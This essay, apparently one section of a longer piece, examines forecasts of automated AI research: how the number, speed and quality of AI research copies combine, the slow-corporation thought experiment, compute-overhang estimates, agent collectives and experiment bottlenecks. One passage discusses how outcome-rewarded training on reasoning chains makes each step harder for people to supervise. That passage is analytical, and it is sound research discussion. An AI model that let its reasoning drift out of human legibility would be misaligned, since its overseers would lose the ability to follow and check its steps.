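|---|---|---|
| One year | $513,000 | $336,000 |
| Ten years | $591,000 | $718,000 |

Waiting is better when the value halves more slowly than about every 2.6 years. The problems that can best tolerate a two-month wait for an answer are therefore often the ones that can also wait for a cheaper system. A higher value favours buying now, because a year's delay then loses more money while the possible saving stays at $180,000. If every customer waits, developers have less reason to build the expensive model whose answers would train the cheaper one.

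## Numbers, speed and quality in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of very rapid AI progress usually assume that AI systems will take over AI research. A company with such a system could run more copies of it, run each copy faster, or use a more capable version that costs more per answer. Forecasters have to estimate how much research each option would produce.

### More researchers or faster ones

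Economic models of research often assume that adding people gives less than proportional returns, because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. If N researchers each think s times as fast as a normal person,

effective effort = s × N^λ

The duplication exponent λ is 1 if researchers never repeat each other's work, and falls as they repeat more of it. Speed is not raised to the power λ because a researcher who does 30 years of thinking in one year remembers the earlier work and does not repeat it. At λ = 0.4, having 1,000 times as many researchers multiplies research effort by about 16, while having researchers think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30.

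| λ | Effect of 50 times as many researchers | Effect of 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | 16 times |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 126 times |
| 1 | 50 times | 1,000 times |

Forecasts of AI research have used values across much of this range, with little evidence for any of them. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) assumes about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 researchers to 4,000, and a deliberately cautious 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. One commenter replied that 0.4 was about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and said from memory that it came from studies of human software engineers.

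Historical data can't determine λ either, because problems also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up the steady improvement of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. That increase fits a λ of 1 if improving chips has become 18 times harder, but it also fits a λ of 0.4 if improving them has become only 3.2 times harder and duplicated work accounts for the rest.

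Copies of one AI could have a lower λ than people, since they tend to have the same ideas. One reader of the slow-corporation essay suggested that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times each. If one group produces one insight and 1,000 groups produce 20 distinct ones, the exponent is about 0.43. But AI systems might coordinate better than people and avoid some of this repetition, which would raise λ.

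The value of λ determines whether a laboratory with a fixed budget should pay for speed. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs six times as much per token and is up to eight times as fast, so at full speed one fast copy costs as much per hour as 48 ordinary copies. In the formula, the fast copy counts as 8, while the 48 ordinary copies count as 4.7 if λ is 0.4 and 15 if λ is 0.7. Speed is the better purchase if λ is below about 0.54, provided the whole job gets eight times faster, not just token generation.

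The same formula can represent a slow superhuman researcher if it includes an extra factor for quality. If the researcher thinks at a tenth of human speed, then to match a thousand ordinary researchers, an hour of its thinking has to be worth about 160 hours of theirs at λ = 0.4, or about 1,260 hours at λ = 0.7. But because the formula treats quality as interchangeable with speed, it can't represent a problem that ordinary researchers would never solve.

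### The slow corporation

Some people doubt that automated researchers would speed up AI progress much, because the computing power available for experiments would stay the same. Greenblatt and the forecaster Lifland examine this view with three imaginary companies that have the same total computing for research, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
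|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mix | All equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and SlowCorp's week represents a year in which staff think at roughly one-fiftieth of human speed. Readers are meant to ignore side effects of the different time spans, such as AutomatedCorp's seeming ability to run one experiment for five years.

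Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire progress in a tenth of a year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is 20-fold. Someone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would hardly be faster, has to explain why returns to research labour happen to run out at today's level.

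With their values of λ, effective effort rises about 150-fold in the first step and 160-fold in the second, before counting the better staff. A 20-fold speed-up is far below that, so the guess already includes a large reduction for limited computing. They think a speed-up above 20-fold would probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year.

Whether the two steps are alike depends on how labour and computing combine. If progress is a power of effective effort, equal proportional changes in effort give equal proportional changes in progress. But if every experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing, and NormalCorp has just enough of each, then cutting labour slows progress in proportion, while adding labour doesn't speed it up.

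Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that NormalCorp sits at such a point. The computing available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, and it would be a coincidence if the balance had reached that point just now. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. For these aliens, automation would mean going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and the aliens could make the same argument that extra labour was about to stop helping.

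Readers found a weakness in the appeal to history. The largest training runs grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of experiments near full scale may not have grown much. AutomatedCorp can run no more of these experiments than NormalCorp, which matters if their number limits progress. It could instead aim for a smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the compute, and test ideas near that scale. This would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which might be worthwhile if research then went 20 times as fast.

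How well small experiments predict large ones therefore matters. One reader doubted that researchers could have discovered reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of 2019's GPT-2, because those models were too weak to show the effect. But developers still use the transformer and other designs that came from much smaller experiments, so at least some findings carry over to larger models.

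The most damaging objection is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher but no methods for using them, because researchers developed today's methods for a very different ratio of people to chips. If SlowCorp had always had this ratio, it would have automated its routine tests long ago and would do much better. Part of its failure therefore comes from the sudden change, and that part has no counterpart in AutomatedCorp. Losing labour would still slow research down, but the size of the slowdown is harder to estimate, and so is the gain from adding labour.

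### Many mediocre systems before a smart one

The slow-corporation essay assumes AIs that do research as well as the best people. Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could automate research before reaching that level, because a developer that can afford to train a model can also afford to run a huge number of copies.

The argument starts from the ratio of training cost to running cost. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as running it. If a cluster of chips trains a model on D tokens in T seconds, and uses its chips equally well afterward, it can then generate

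3 × D / T

tokens a second. The number of parameters cancels out, because a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion. Developers usually train larger models on more text as well, so a more expensive model tends to come with a cluster that can run more copies of it.

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates how many copies of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could run on the cluster that trained it. The cluster had about 24,000 H100 chips, and each could generate about 2,000 tokens a second, for a total of 48 million tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies at once. A developer that trained the same model on a tenth of the chips over ten times as long could run only 120,000 copies.

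Finnveden's own estimate assumes that a quarter of the world's AI chips at the time run such AI systems. Even if training the model had taken a year on all of these chips, they could generate at least 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 460,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

At this output, the AI systems would do 230 times as much thinking as all human researchers combined, if there were 100,000 researchers and one token were worth one second of a researcher's thought. AI would therefore overtake people while a token was still worth much less than a second of human thought. The systems would be mediocre in this sense, and would get their results by thinking for a long time, dividing tasks into small pieces, or generating many solutions and choosing the best.

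Duplication weakens this conclusion, by an amount that depends on whether the developer runs many slow copies or fewer fast ones. With λ at 0.4 and 23 million copies each producing one token a second, a token must be worth at least about a ninth of a second of human thought for AI to match people. If 460,000 copies produce the same total at 50 tokens a second each, the threshold falls to about a ninetieth of a second.

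The argument also depends on numbers or speed making up for a lack of ability, as Finnveden acknowledged. Otherwise people would go on doing most of the research until AI became capable enough, and then lose their lead all at once. Repeated attempts may not make up for a lack of ability, since GPT-6 Astra failed all 172 attempts on 56 of the Erdős conjectures. A reader of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* asked whether intelligence "stacks", and thought that even a hundred thousand copies of GPT-4 would not add up to a much later model. He expected future AI groups to resemble human organisations, which do far more work than one person without being much smarter.

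Finnveden made the argument before OpenAI released o1 and later models that reason at length. Long reasoning fits his point about single tokens, since a system that needs thousands of them for a hard step gets its results from a lot of ordinary thinking. But it is a problem for his claim about numbers. If a model needs 5 million tokens to do what a researcher does in an hour, and generates 50 tokens a second, it takes about 28 hours. The 460,000 copies would then do the work of about 16,600 people, fewer than the 100,000 human researchers already working. Tokens late in a long chain also take more compute to generate, so fewer copies could run.

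The first AI able to do top research could therefore be slow and expensive even with a large training cluster available. Greenblatt and Lifland also find it plausible that heavy use of reasoning would at first mean fewer and slower AI researchers, but they expect numbers and speed to rise quickly afterward as costs fall.

Finnveden hoped that people could more easily supervise systems that think in small steps, because few steps would be too large for a person to follow. He later accepted that results from o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, might undermine part of this hope. Developers now train models on whole chains of reasoning and reward the final result, so training does less to keep each step understandable to a person.

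His argument could also fail because AI abilities are uneven. AI might surpass people at one research task after another, with a modest number of highly capable specialists handling each. Large numbers of mediocre generalist AIs might then never do most of the research.

### Collectives as a path to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* by Genewein and colleagues, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, describes four paths from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models with more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, groups of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. The paths can reinforce each other. For example, more computing power allows both larger models and larger groups of agents.

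They consider their estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute conservative. At that rate, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold in ten years, so for every AI instance running today, the world could run more instances than there are people. They also cite MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year. If speed and quality stayed the same, that would raise effective research effort only 3.6-fold a year at λ = 0.4.

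The path through groups matters most if individual systems stop improving at about human level. This could happen, for example, if models trained on human writing cannot form fundamentally new concepts. Growth in computing power could still produce superhuman organisations, even if none of their members was a genius.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such groups would gain linearly or superlinearly. Gains could also be sublinear, which is what experiments with teams of agents have supported so far. Genewein and colleagues also list as open questions for which tasks groups become more intelligent than their members, and whether running more instances adds more intelligence per unit of computing than enlarging individual models.

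They do describe how group gains could compound. If specialists do a job with less computing, the group can use what it saves to run more specialists, which can further reduce the computing needed. But they note that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, since the members are usually one general model with different instructions. The efficiency gains come mostly from working in parallel.

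In the *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what the whole system did for the economy.

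They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the problem, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. Intelligence would grow "like a city", and progress would depend on designing both good agents and good institutions for them.

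Part of their evidence comes from single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B often reads like a debate between different viewpoints, with questions and corrections. Strengthening this pattern improved accuracy, and training that rewarded only right answers also produced more of it. These findings support the value of disagreement, but they do not show that separate agents are necessary. If one model can produce the debate alone, giving it more tokens may work as well as adding agents, which is what Tran and Kiela found at most of the budgets they tested.

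Total wages in American cities grow with population to the power of about 1.12. If a society of agents followed the same rule, a thousandfold increase in its size would multiply total output by about 2,300 and output per agent by about 2.3, so nearly all of the growth would come from having more agents.

Even so, 2,300 is far more than the 16 that a thousandfold increase in researchers yields at λ = 0.4. The two figures measure different things. A city's residents mostly do separate jobs, so two bakers produce twice as much bread as one, whereas two researchers who make the same discovery add no more than one would. Large numbers of agents could therefore add a great deal to the economy but much less to the pace of research. In a related argument, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that private research accounts for about 10 percent of productivity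 growth, compared with 50 percent for investment in more equipment and buildings per worker.

### Telling the scenarios apart

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in 2025, relies on both the number of AI copies and their speed. Greenblatt and Lifland took the figures for AutomatedCorp, 200,000 copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person, from the scenario's forecast of when superhuman AI researchers will arrive. At least in Greenblatt's version of the estimate, the factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working day and night and some benefit from better coordination. Compared with 4,000 human researchers, the extra copies multiply research effort by 4.8 at λ = 0.4, while their speed multiplies it by 50. The scenario therefore depends much more on the copies' speed than on their number.

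Researchers could test the speed assumption by timing whole research projects. In the tests by Cerebras described earlier, tokens came up to 14 times as fast, but whole tasks finished only 5.6 times as fast. If research projects show a similar gap, thinking 50 times as fast will speed them up by much less than 50 times. To measure λ, researchers could give the same open problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and count the different useful results. An exponent near 0.7 would mean that large numbers of copies are valuable in themselves, while one near 0.3 would mean that progress depends mostly on speed and quality.

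Evans and colleagues give no growth rates or dates, so their view is harder to test. It would gain support if groups beat single agents on the same budget by a margin that widened as the budget grew, and if groups with different roles and institutions did clearly better than the same number of copies without them. Equal-budget experiments have mostly favoured single agents, and copies of one model share most of their errors. But those experiments used small teams with simple rules. Evans and colleagues point out that AI developers have hardly begun to use what social scientists know about hierarchy, team size and structured disagreement, so the results are weak evidence about an organisation of a million agents.

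### When experiments set the pace

Both kinds of scenario face the same limit if research has to wait for experiments. If waiting takes up half of NormalCorp's time and can't be shortened, then by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. With 160 times the effective effort, a 20-fold speed-up is possible only if waiting takes up no more than about 4 percent of the time, unless better researchers can learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments.

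Running AI researchers also takes chips that their experiments could use. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a fifth of AutomatedCorp's computing runs the researchers and the rest is available for other work, including experiments. Doubling the number of researchers would use two fifths, leaving a quarter less computing for experiments and other work. At λ = 0.4, it would increase the researchers' effective effort by 32 percent. A better-organised group might waste fewer experiments, but its researchers and experiments would still have to share the same chips.

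Outside computing, the limits are often stricter. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions take time, that nobody can build better chips as fast as they can think, and that simulations of complex living things are not accurate enough to replace the real things. More laboratories can run more experiments at once, but they don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

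Slow thinking is less of a disadvantage when experiments take a long time. If each experiment takes two weeks, fast researchers who plan the next one instantly can complete 26 rounds a year. A more capable system that needs three days to plan each experiment completes about 21.5. If 10 percent of the fast researchers' experiments lead to a useful result and 20 percent of the slow system's do, the slow system gets 4.3 useful results a year and the fast researchers get 2.6.
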